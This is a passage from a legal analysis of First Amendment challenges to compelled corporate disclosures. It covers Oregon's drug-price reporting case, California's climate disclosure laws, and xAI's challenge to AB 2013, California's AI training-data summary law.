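Because it had classified the reports as commercial speech, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It did not decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied, since the law passed the stricter one. Oregon's interest was in reducing information asymmetries, the gap between what a drug's seller and its buyers know about its price. Once a court accepts that interest as substantial, a disclosure law can fairly easily meet the rest of the Central Hudson test. A report on why a price rose directly narrows the gap. Oregon could also point to the law's limited reach, since it covers only relatively expensive drugs with steep price increases.

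The main complaint against the decision is that an interest in closing the knowledge gap between sellers and customers could support almost any disclosure about a product, because almost every seller knows more about its product than its customers do. Kavanaugh had raised the same objection in the meat-labelling case.

### The Supreme Court petition

PhRMA asked the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026 to review the decision. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018, because Sean O'Day has replaced Andrew Stolfi as head of the Oregon agency. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the two questions. The first is whether a reporting requirement receives and survives intermediate scrutiny as long as it aims to correct "product-specific" "information asymmetries". The second is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever claim that a state has taken their trade secrets.

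PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as "alone among the courts of appeals" in letting governments compel product-specific narratives on these terms. The first question oversimplifies Koh's holding, since she also asked whether the reports expressed anything beyond their commercial content, but it identifies the part of her reasoning that matters most to the holding.

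The justices have shown more interest in this petition than in most. Oregon waived its right to respond in March, but two weeks later the Court asked it to respond. On 22 June the Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan says that the Court makes about a dozen such requests a term and quotes an estimate that it grants review in 70–75% of those cases. That estimate is probably high, and the request doesn't commit the Court to taking the case.

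In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the Ninth Circuit that an application for a stay, which would have suspended that court's ruling, was pending at the Supreme Court under the number 25A806. The Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that 25A806 was a request for an extra month to file the petition, which Justice Elena Kagan had granted on 12 January.

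*Stolfi* therefore still binds other Ninth Circuit panels, but a reversal would affect laws well beyond drug pricing. If the justices held that commercial speech means only proposals to sell something, Oregon would have to defend its law under strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the Berkeley phone case and the San Francisco soda case support the same framework without *Stolfi*. Those cases would support less of it, because both concerned messages aimed at people looking at an advertisement or buying a product, and neither dealt with a stand-alone report.

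### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez: reports on climate

The Ninth Circuit decided its third reporting case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on 9 November 2026, nine days before xAI's argument. The case concerned two climate disclosure laws that Newsom signed in 2023. They made California the first US state to require such disclosures, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

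SB 253 covers companies that do business in California and have annual revenue of more than $1 billion. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, under three headings that companies and regulators already use:

- Scope 1 is emissions from sources that the company owns or directly controls.
- Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 is all other indirect emissions, from its suppliers through to the people who use its products.

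For a large bakery company, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas its ovens burn, and Scope 2 would include emissions from generating the electricity for its lights. Scope 3 would include emissions from the fertiliser used on the wheat farms and from customers' use of toasters.

SB 261 has a lower revenue threshold, $500 million, and its required disclosures are less numerical. Every two years, a company would have to publish a report on its climate-related financial risks and what it is doing to reduce or adapt to them. These include physical risks, such as flooding, and risks from the economy's move away from fossil fuels.

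Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, and a trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. On appeal, the Chamber's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that neither law regulates commercial speech and that emissions reports do not concern any product or service on offer. The Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. A year later, it ruled for the Chamber's side on one law and for California on the other.

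#### Direct emissions and purchased energy

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, found that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain factual information about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She reasoned that higher emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns, so the figures "function like product warnings in capital markets".

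This goes a step further than *Stolfi*. Oregon's reports were about a drug that a patient or an insurer might buy. An emissions total describes a whole company, and the buyer Nguyen had in mind is an investor deciding whether to put money into it. That investment is a real transaction, but the report can be only loosely connected to it, especially for a private company whose shares nobody can buy on an exchange. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that California should at least have limited the law to public companies.

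Nguyen also explained that *X Corp.* did not control because companies only had to report a quantity of emissions. They did not have to "attribute culpability" for the emissions, give them moral significance or endorse California's climate policy.

The court applied intermediate scrutiny and, as in *Stolfi*, left open whether *Zauderer* would apply. That was consistent with Nguyen's own opinion in the soda case. The Ninth Circuit's version of *Zauderer* requires the disclosure to be information about a product or service, and the majority also did not have to decide whether an emissions figure meets that requirement.

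California put forward three interests, and the court accepted two as substantial: giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. Both were well supported, and together they were enough for the state to win this part. On emissions, the court relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. It rejected the third interest, preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California had complained of companies that advertised themselves as green while lobbying against climate legislation. The court did not consider that inherently misleading, and the record did not show that companies routinely misled anyone when they talked about climate change.

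#### Indirect emissions

Scope 3 reports also consist of numbers, but the majority held that they are not commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and capital transactions. In *Stolfi*, the court had used the word "tethered" to explain why a report was commercial speech.

The court then applied strict scrutiny. Because companies do not hold their suppliers' emissions data, they would have to collect it from businesses throughout their supply chains or estimate it from industry averages and other stand-ins. The court found neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could rely on voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. It also thought the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions was too remote, and it found no relevant evidence that Scope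 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The choice of test made a difference here. The court had rejected the challengers' argument that state-generated estimates could also replace Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports. Under strict scrutiny, the same alternative counted against California, although part of the reason must be that a company can measure the gas it burns much better than it can measure its suppliers' emissions.

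The line between a company's own conduct and everyone else's is also less clear than the ruling suggests. Scope 2 emissions usually come from power stations that somebody else owns. The best argument for counting them as the company's own conduct is that it chooses how much electricity to buy and has the bills, but a bakery also chooses how much flour to buy and has the invoices. The real difference between reporting emissions from electricity and from flour seems to be how far the company must go beyond its own records, and how much it must guess.

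#### Climate-related financial risk

SB 261 failed for a different reason. The required reports were about the company itself, and the state meant them for investors, but the majority held that they called for "subjective ideological assessments". According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected that a company would have to predict uncertain events, such as future climate legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its business model and planning. The majority considered this "a speculative and contested policy question", which companies had to answer within a framework the state prescribed.

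Here too the court found milder alternatives. California could encourage voluntary disclosure, and if it wanted lower emissions it could regulate emissions.

The court's stronger point was that SB 261 combined forecasts with value judgements on a politically divisive subject, as AB 587 had done with moderation policies. The objection to prediction can't be the whole explanation, because federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe their main risks, which always involves some forecasting. It is less clear how the judges would treat a forecast on an uncontroversial subject.

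#### How firm the ruling is

Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest. The third member of the panel, Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, is a visiting trial judge from New York, so only one of the panel's two Ninth Circuit judges supported the whole ruling. WilmerHale expects further review and puts the deadline for asking a larger panel to rehear the case at around 23 November.

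The decision is also preliminary, and both sides can bring more evidence when the case returns to the trial court. The trial judge must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can operate without it. If it isn't, California could lose the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports too, even though the Ninth Circuit found them probably constitutional. Companies had to file the first of those reports on 10 November, the day after the ruling.

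### What separates the laws upheld from those blocked

| Required disclosure | What the company must describe | Commercial speech? | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587, category reports | How it defines and moderates disputed kinds of content | No | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Oregon H.B. 4005 | Price increases for its own drugs, and the reasons | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Upheld |
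| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from its operations and purchased energy | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed for now |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and others | No | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 261 | Its climate-related financial risks and its response | No | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for now |

In all five rulings, the disclosure requirement survived if the court called the disclosure commercial and failed if the court called it non-commercial. That classification depended mostly on whether the company was describing its own products or operations, whether it could answer with facts and without taking a position on a disputed public question, and whether the answer was closely related to a purchase or an investment.

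A law apparently needs to meet all three conditions. AB 587 required platforms to report on their own conduct, but it failed because the answers would have revealed their politics. The Scope 3 requirement called for figures with no opinion in them, but it failed because they were mostly about other people's emissions. SB 261 required companies to report risks to their own business, which investors plainly care about, but it failed because the reports involved value judgements.

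In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit treated a company's speech as commercial even though the company wished to stay silent and the subject was politically sensitive. The court did not object to requiring prose as such, since Oregon can demand a written explanation of a price. Explanations are still the hardest disclosures to classify. The court has treated reasons for a price increase as commercial speech and reasons for a moderation policy as non-commercial, but it has not said how it would classify a company's reasons for a decision that concerns neither price nor politics.

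## Which test governs a summary of training data?

A summary of training data consists mostly of facts about something a company offers to the public, plus a few explanations of purpose. The facts resemble those in Oregon's price reports. The explanations could resemble either those reports or the hate-speech reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Judge Bernal thought Oregon's law was the closer match. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported that xAI told the Ninth Circuit his decision was "flawed from top to bottom".

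xAI has made its case for strict scrutiny in three documents: the motion it filed with Bernal in January 2026, the brief it filed at the Supreme Court in March to support the drug manufacturers in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit in May. Much of the case is an attack on *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's law, because Bernal relied on it.

### Does a summary have to propose a transaction?

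xAI starts from the narrow definition of commercial speech. Both the March brief and the opening brief state that the Supreme Court has "defined" the category to cover only "speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction". A description of datasets offers nothing for sale and names no price. In March xAI added that speech does not become commercial merely because it mentions a product or because the speaker has a financial motive. According to its opening brief, the company has no such motive here anyway, since it would rather publish nothing.

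Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology traced the quotation to *United Foods*, a case about mushroom advertising. The Supreme Court wrote there that commercial speech is "usually defined as" speech that does no more than propose a transaction. xAI left out "usually" in both briefs. The word allows for other kinds of commercial speech, which the Ninth Circuit has recognized, most fully in *Stolfi*. An ordinary panel cannot adopt xAI's definition while *Stolfi* stands, which is presumably why the company also took the argument to the Supreme Court.

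The point about motive is weaker still, because *Stolfi* had already rejected the idea that a seller's reluctance makes a product disclosure non-commercial.

xAI also tries to distinguish *Stolfi*. Oregon's manufacturers report to a state agency, its opening brief points out, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that Oregon's agency publishes much of what it receives, and that Bernal cited *Stolfi* mainly for the general point that tests designed for advertising fit compelled disclosures badly.

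The distinction could help either side. Making a company publish a statement on its own website is a greater intrusion than making it send a form to a regulator, but it also puts the statement closer to the customer, where commercial speech usually occurs. xAI also undercut the distinction in its March brief in Washington, where it complained that, under *Stolfi*, it does not matter whether a business is communicating with the public, a government body or a shopper at the till. xAI may argue both that *Stolfi* is wrong and that it does not apply, but reading the decision so broadly in Washington makes it harder to escape in California.

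California Attorney General Bonta argues in his brief that the law provides "important factual information" to people choosing between models, and that this is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

Bernal had reasoned similarly in his order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes at length. He noted that the Ninth Circuit had allowed required disclosures that gave people information about "actual or potential" transactions without proposing one, and wrote, "That is precisely what A.B. 2013 does." His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model's training data included certain medical or scientific material, to judge whether the model is reliable enough for the job.

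### The comparison with ingredient labels

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". It also mentions labels that list alcohol percentages on drinks, countries of origin on meat, and active and inactive ingredients on medicines. All of these describe what went into a product, and people commonly treat them as commercial information. The group adds that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing before Bernal, while arguing that the data was a trade secret. In the March brief, xAI calls its training process its "secret sauce" and mentions Coca-Cola's formula in the same sentence as its training data.

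xAI is not necessarily contradicting itself, because a label is not a recipe. A shopper can read that a sauce contains vinegar and spices without learning which spices, how much of each, or how long to cook them. The comparison therefore supports a summary about as detailed as a label. CAIDP points out that developers don't have to publish source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the more California demands about individual datasets, the less its law resembles a label and the more it resembles a demand for the recipe.

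xAI argues in its motion that consumers judge a model by what it produces, and that few could evaluate one from the size or source of its datasets. Some faults are hard to find by trying the product, though. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers say nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. One of their examples is benchmark contamination, which occurs when questions from a test are in the training data, so that the model's score overstates its ability. A high-level summary might not reveal that particular problem. The example still shows that facts about training data can be facts about the quality of the product, and for deciding whether the speech is commercial, that connection matters more than how many customers would read the summary.

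### A company that would rather say nothing

In its March brief, xAI also makes a fallback argument in case the summaries count as commercial in subject. It argues that the lighter tests suit companies that have already chosen to speak, because a silent company has said nothing for the state to restrict or correct.

To support this, xAI cites a footnote in *Glickman* (1997), a case about fruit growers who had to pay for generic advertising. In the footnote, the Supreme Court questioned why *Central Hudson*, which "involved a restriction on commercial speech", should govern a case about compelled payments. But the Court upheld the payments, so it hardly follows that strict scrutiny should replace *Central Hudson*.

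xAI also offers a thought experiment. Suppose Oregon had banned drug manufacturers from explaining their prices. The company finds it hard to imagine the Ninth Circuit applying anything other than strict scrutiny, and thinks a law requiring the explanation should get the same treatment. It relies on a line from *Riley* about the "constitutional equivalence of compelled speech and compelled silence". The rest of that line, which xAI also quotes, limits the equivalence to "fully protected expression". So the argument works only if the price explanation is not commercial speech, which is the point in dispute.

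Under *Zauderer*, courts treat disclosure requirements for commercial speech more leniently than bans because disclosures add to what customers know. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who goes further. In his view, the Constitution protects commercial speech so that accurate information reaches the public, and the speaker's autonomy "is not at stake". That may be too strong, because a company can have good reasons for staying quiet. xAI says its silence keeps valuable information from rivals. That is a real interest, but it is easier to describe as an interest in property than in self-expression.

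It is also a stretch to call xAI silent. The company offers Grok to the public and, according to its January motion, publishes "model cards" describing how its models perform because consumers find them useful. It discusses its product freely except for one aspect. Zauderer similarly advertised his fees but left out the costs, although Ohio wanted the disclosure inside an advertisement he had chosen to run.

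AB 2013 does not tie its disclosure to any such advertisement, and this is the strongest part of xAI's argument. A jam maker that never advertises must still list its ingredients, but that list goes on the jar. For an online service, the closest equivalent to packaging is probably the developer's website. But the statute does not require the summary to appear where people sign up or pay, and xAI put its own at the end of a safety framework that few customers would open.

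Under current Ninth Circuit law, xAI's argument about silence probably does not matter. The court applied Central Hudson to Oregon's price-reporting requirement even though the manufacturers were not advertising when they had to report. The argument can succeed only if the Supreme Court disagrees with the Ninth Circuit.

### Do the exemptions favour a viewpoint?

xAI's January motion contains a more serious accusation, that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. The act exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. xAI interprets this as a judgement that training data for those purposes is important enough to keep secret and that data for "less-favored ideas", such as a creative-writing model, is not.

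xAI ties the exemptions to concern about bias. A state Senate analysis of the bill mentions helping to "identify and mitigate biases" and "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI argues that because a model's answers depend on its data, making developers disclose the data is an indirect way to influence the opinions their models express. The March brief does not make this argument, since it concerns Oregon's law. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, still lists viewpoint discrimination as part of the company's case.

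The exemptions are poor evidence of viewpoint discrimination. They depend on what a system is for and, for the defence exemption, who can use it, not on any opinion that a developer or a model expresses. The developer of a chatbot built to please conservatives must disclose the same twelve topics as the developer of one built to please socialists, and a system used solely to operate aircraft has no rival opinion for California to suppress. Sokhansanj called the exemptions argument in xAI's complaint weak.

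The precedents xAI cites also fit badly. In *City of Austin* (2022), a billboard case, the Supreme Court warned that a law can use a sign's purpose as a stand-in for its subject. That warning would help show that AB 2013 is content-based, a different and less damaging charge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont had restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing drugs while allowing other uses, and its legislature had openly objected to the marketers' message. California has not singled out a message in that way.

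The quotations about bias support xAI's case more strongly. Bernal traced the phrase about "riddled" data to the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and noted that it came from no legislator and was not in the statute. That addresses the harsher phrase but does not clearly address the milder one, which is on an earlier page of the same analysis and which xAI presents as the law's purpose.

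A legislature can want people to notice bias without preferring one kind of bias to another. None of the twelve topics requires a developer to say whether its data is biased, and Bernal found no sign in the statute of a plan to censor models because of their data. He accepted that some customers would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically slanted, and thought they were entitled to do so. Similarly, a country-of-origin label on meat is still about the meat even if some shoppers use it to boycott a country.

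xAI says elsewhere in the motion that developers might drop datasets they fear California would consider too biased. The worry is understandable if the state can punish a developer for the data it discloses, but AB 2013 gives it no such power. A developer might still drop a dataset because customers dislike it, which is a normal consequence of telling customers about a product.

### Where would California's theory stop?

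xAI's strongest objection is that the argument for AB 2013 would justify making companies disclose almost anything. It develops this at length in the March brief, mostly with examples. Consumers might like to know why Hermès charges what it does and how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag. They might want to know whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws, how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works, or whether a car company privately thinks a competitor's SUV is better than its own. All of this could influence a purchase, so under *Stolfi*, xAI says, a state could require all of it.

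In its brief, xAI also accuses the Ninth Circuit of circular reasoning. In *Stolfi*, the court asked whether information improves the "free flow of commercial information" and whether it bears on a transaction. xAI argues that any fact that helps a buyer decide will automatically meet both conditions. Speech would then count as commercial, xAI says, because the speaker is a company that makes products, regardless of the setting. The company cites *Citizens United* (2010), the decision on corporate political spending, for the principle that the government should not discriminate among speakers.

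Much of this criticism is fair as applied to the words xAI quotes, because "free flow of commercial information" excludes very little. But the court also relied on Oregon's reports having "no independent expressive meaning" and being close to the sale of a product. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Oregon told the Supreme Court that *Stolfi* had applied settled law and that the manufacturers were disputing only how "circumstance-specific doctrines" applied to them. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it gives little guidance to a company that wants to know in advance what a state can demand.

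The Ninth Circuit has since set a firmer limit on what counts as commercial speech. In November, the court found in *Sanchez* that Scope 3 emissions reports were too remote from a company's own operations and capital transactions to qualify. The number of steps between the information and the purchase evidently does matter, although xAI wrote in March that it is "simply irrelevant" under the court's approach.

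On that reasoning, a law about the conduct of Apple's suppliers would probably face strict scrutiny. *X Corp.* would be the nearest precedent for a law requiring a car company to give its opinion of a competitor's SUV, because both involve a compelled judgement, although a car is hardly a "politically fraught" subject. The court's reasoning seems to allow a law requiring Hermès to explain its prices, since that requirement looks a lot like Oregon's law. It is less clear how the court would treat a law requiring Hermès to explain why it chose one customer over another. *Sanchez* also broadened what counts as commercial by treating a company's own emissions as commercial information for investors.

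Most of AB 2013's topics fall well inside that line. A developer chooses its datasets, keeps records of many of them, and uses them to make the product that Californians are deciding whether to use. That connection is closer than the one between a bakery and a wheat farm's fertiliser. But a court that upholds AB 2013 should be able to explain what else it would allow, and Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the question of limits when the Ninth Circuit heard the case.

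### Why Bernal chose Central Hudson

Bernal accepted part of xAI's argument. He considered the law probably content-based and, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, treated strict scrutiny as the default for a public disclosure requirement unless the speech is commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial and distinguished *X Corp.*, reasoning that AB 587 would have made platforms reveal opinions on contested subjects, while AB 2013 calls for information about datasets. He then had to choose between the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests.

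He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required speech factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the Zauderer test. But he applied Central Hudson instead. He reasoned that the Supreme Court had made only limited use of Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and had used Central Hudson for advertisements that were not inherently misleading. He found AB 2013 "even further afield" from the lawyer's advertisement in Zauderer.

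Bernal relied on Central Hudson, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* correctly describes the review as intermediate scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, in a footnote to its brief, mistakenly refers to the "Zauderer framework on which the district court relied". The order also says, confusingly, that the "Plaintiff" wanted Zauderer. This is probably a slip, because xAI's motion never cites the case and its lenient test would help California.

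Bernal's choice is hard to reconcile with precedent. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer can apply to a law with no connection to consumer deception. The Supreme Court's limited use of the test might be a good reason for that Court to confine it, but Bernal, as a trial judge in California, has to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

Bernal had some support in *Stolfi*, where the Ninth Circuit also went straight to Central Hudson. But skipping Zauderer did not hurt Oregon, because its law passed the stricter test. Bernal found only that xAI had not shown AB 2013 would probably fail that test, and he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law required more than necessary. His statement that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning referred to Central Hudson. That possibility would presumably have looked smaller under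 Zauderer, which he might have been inclined to find satisfied.

### The argument for a more lenient test

According to Transformer, California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology both want the Ninth Circuit to use "rational basis" review, under which the government needs only a reasonable justification for its law. Legal Advocates uses that phrase for the Zauderer test when a disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit's version of the test is slightly more demanding because it also requires a substantial government interest and forbids undue burdens.

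The difference between Central Hudson and Zauderer matters most for a law with twelve topics. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Central Hudson gives a judge more room to ask whether the legislature required too much, even if it could have required some disclosure. xAI could concede that a sentence about data sources is acceptable and still challenge the requirements to disclose collection dates or the number of data points. Under Zauderer, California would not have to show that it had chosen the shortest useful list. Transformer also reports a concern that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing over disclosure laws and delaying them.

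The March brief argues that *Zauderer* covers only proposals to sell something, and among those only misleading advertising, so AB 2013 would fall outside it on both counts. The brief concedes in a footnote, citing *NIFLA*, that "health and safety warnings" may also qualify because they have a long history.

The footnote omits the other category that *NIFLA* declined to question, factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That category does not depend on anyone being misled. The *NIFLA* passage does not prove that *Zauderer* governs all such disclosures, because the Court said only that it was not questioning them. But the passage is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the exception covers only misleading advertising and long-established warnings.

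Sokhansanj notes that the Supreme Court also recently declined to hear a challenge to graphic cigarette warnings, leaving in place a ruling that treated them as factual and uncontroversial. The Court could have used the case to narrow the test. Like its refusal to hear the Berkeley phone case, this sets no precedent, but it leaves the Ninth Circuit's broader reading intact.

The Knight First Amendment Institute reaches a similar position based on listeners' interests. It argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about commercial products reach the public without unduly burdening the speaker. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Institute says governments should have "substantial leeway" to pass such laws, and its legal fellow Stephany Kim argues that the companies building AI systems should not also decide what the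 public gets to know about them.

The Institute's support for California carries some weight because a free-speech organisation has reason to worry about giving governments leeway to compel speech. But its argument that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers could be awkward for California. xAI could reply that a disclosure intended for citizens concerns public affairs, so the state should not benefit from the more lenient test for commercial speech. California would be safer arguing that the summaries inform customers, and that citizens may read them too.

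Precedent favors California's argument for applying Zauderer in the Ninth Circuit. It is still unclear whether a stand-alone website posting is close enough to a product to qualify, and whether every topic is factual and uncontroversial.

### Three topics under the Zauderer test

Under the Berkeley phone decision, a disclosure is factual if it is literally true and not misleading. That test favors AB 2013, because xAI writes its own summary. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says xAI has dropped its argument that the disclosures are non-factual or controversial. But the group also says xAI compares two of the topics about purpose to the opinions in *X Corp.*, so the objection remains part of the argument over commercial speech. The twelve topics differ too much to assume that the same answer applies to all of them.

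#### Where the data came from

The first topic, "the sources or owners of the datasets", is the easiest for California to defend, because whether a developer collected public web pages, licensed an archive or used its customers' conversations is a question of fact. Sokhansanj and Arnold use training-data sources as their example of a fact that helps people evaluate a model, and contrast it with an assessment of possible bias, which would require interpretation.

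The statute says "sources or owners", so naming the source should usually be enough. Identifying the owner of every page in a large collection of web text could take a great deal of research and involve disputed legal questions. If California insisted on owners as well, the disclosure would start to resemble a Scope 3 report, because a company would have to guess at facts about third parties.

A disclosure might embarrass a developer, for instance by revealing that it trained on a rival's outputs or on a website known for abuse. But a fact is not controversial in the relevant legal sense just because it is embarrassing or because readers may draw political conclusions from it. A developer that says it used posts from a particular social network has not taken a position on whether the network is biased.

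#### Whether the data includes copyrighted material

The fifth topic is factual but involves some law. A developer must say whether its datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain. The statute requires an answer only about the datasets, not about a particular photograph, whose status might be hard to determine. Copyright protects most new writing automatically, so the datasets for a chatbot trained on large parts of the public internet almost certainly include copyrighted material.

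Training AI on copyrighted work is controversial, and authors, newspapers and developers are fighting in court over whether doing so without permission is lawful. *NIFLA* gives xAI some support, because the Court refused to treat abortion as an uncontroversial topic even though the licensed clinics' notice was accurate.

But the dispute over AI training is mostly about whether developers may use copyrighted work, and a developer can make the disclosure without taking a side. It may have a licence or believe that the law allows the use without one. The glyphosate warning was different because it conveyed the disputed claim itself, that the chemical was a cancer risk. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit also refused to treat price reports as controversial just because people argue about drug prices. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also cites *Bolger*, in which the Supreme Court said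 that an advertisement does not gain full protection merely because it links a product to a public debate.

The summaries that OpenAI and xAI posted suggest that a developer has to concede little. OpenAI says copyright may protect some of its data. xAI says it has the necessary rights to use its datasets. That is a position on the legal dispute, but xAI chose to state it. The copyright topic probably passes, though with more risk than the topic on sources. A court that focused more on the subject than on the exact statement required could reach the opposite result.

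#### Why the developer cleaned the data

xAI's best argument concerns the ninth topic, which requires a developer to say whether it cleaned or modified the data and, if so, the "intended purpose" of doing so. Whether the developer cleaned the data is a straightforward fact, but the purpose is a reason for a decision. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit treated a platform's reasons for its moderation policies as different in kind from the policies themselves.

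Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true of routine work such as removing duplicates, broken text and spam, but less true when a developer removes what it considers propaganda, hate speech or medical misinformation. A full and honest explanation would then reveal opinions about contested subjects, much as the AB 587 reports would have. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to another California law that the Ninth Circuit blocked, which would have made online businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. A detailed account of why a developer filtered certain text could come close to that kind of opinion.

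The problem is smaller under AB 2013 because the law calls for a high-level summary and supplies no list of disputed categories, so a developer can describe its purpose in its own words. The general purposes that xAI and OpenAI have stated reveal no political views. *Stolfi* allowed Oregon to require reasons for a price increase, and Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have also applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule requiring companies to disclose why they buy back their own shares. A reason can therefore be factual enough for *Zauderer*, at least when it explains an ordinary business decision.

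Whether this topic passes will depend on how much detail California demands. "To remove duplicates and improve accuracy" is a factual and uncontroversial answer. If the attorney general rejected that answer and required a developer to explain why it had excluded particular political websites, xAI's comparison with *X Corp.* would be much stronger.

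## Does the public's interest in training data justify the law?

Even if the summaries are commercial speech, California needs a substantial interest in requiring them under both Central Hudson and the Ninth Circuit's version of Zauderer. Central Hudson demands more proof that the law serves that interest. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person because the state had not shown, as Central Hudson requires, that the ban would reduce real harms "to a material degree". The Court added that judges applying Central Hudson may not "supplant the precise interests put forward by the State with other suppositions". So it matters which benefits California has claimed for the summaries and when it claimed them.

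### What legislators had in mind

The two sections that AB 2013 added to the Civil Code contain no statement of purpose. The main record of the law's purpose is a set of analyses from 2024, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes in its brief.

Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, the bill's author, said consumers could use the information to decide whether they had confidence in a system, compare it with its competitors, or guard against its shortcomings. According to two Senate analyses, transparency about training data also helps to identify bias and address hallucinations, which are false statements that a model outputs as fact. The analyses also covered privacy and copyright. The Assembly's privacy committee complained that developers racing for data had scraped websites indiscriminately and collected "images containing child pornography."

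### What the state and its supporters told the courts

California's case before Judge Bernal seems to have been narrower. His order describes the law's aim as "transparency for consumers". MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI told the Ninth Circuit "consumer curiosity" was the only interest the state had asserted in his court. That label is probably xAI's rather than the state's, and xAI has a reason to use it because courts have held that curiosity is not a sufficient interest.

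On appeal, California argues that consumers need accurate information to guide their purchases, Transformer reports. Popular AI adds that the state wants people to be able to compare systems and identify possible sources of their biases or limitations. Irwin gave a similar rationale in 2024, so the argument is not new. xAI can still object if the state's lawyers did not develop it when arguing before Bernal, because appeals courts normally decide cases on the arguments and evidence presented to the lower court.

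The state's supporters go much further. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the summaries also serve public health, child safety and privacy, and that any one of these interests would be enough to justify the law. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, calls transparency a precondition for competition and says disclosures can help reveal market concentration. CAIDP warns that someone could use a model to help build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It thinks the best safeguard is probably to remove certain material from the training data, and points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so.

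Under *Edenfield*, a court cannot adopt these reasons merely because an outside group proposed them. The court has a stronger basis for considering privacy, copyright, bias and child safety than the other reasons, because legislative analyses mentioned them before the law passed. When the D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, it relied partly on what members of Congress had said about informed choice. The passages that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes from the 2024 analyses do not mention public health or market concentration.

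The more ambitious the interest, the harder it is to prove that the law serves it. Preventing child abuse is clearly a substantial interest, and the group cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, up 26,362% from 2024. But California would have to show that a summary on a developer's website helps prevent such abuse. Studies provided that kind of evidence for some of the emissions reports in the climate case. If California claims only an interest in better-informed customers, the summaries can serve that interest just by informing them.

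### Where the curiosity rule comes from

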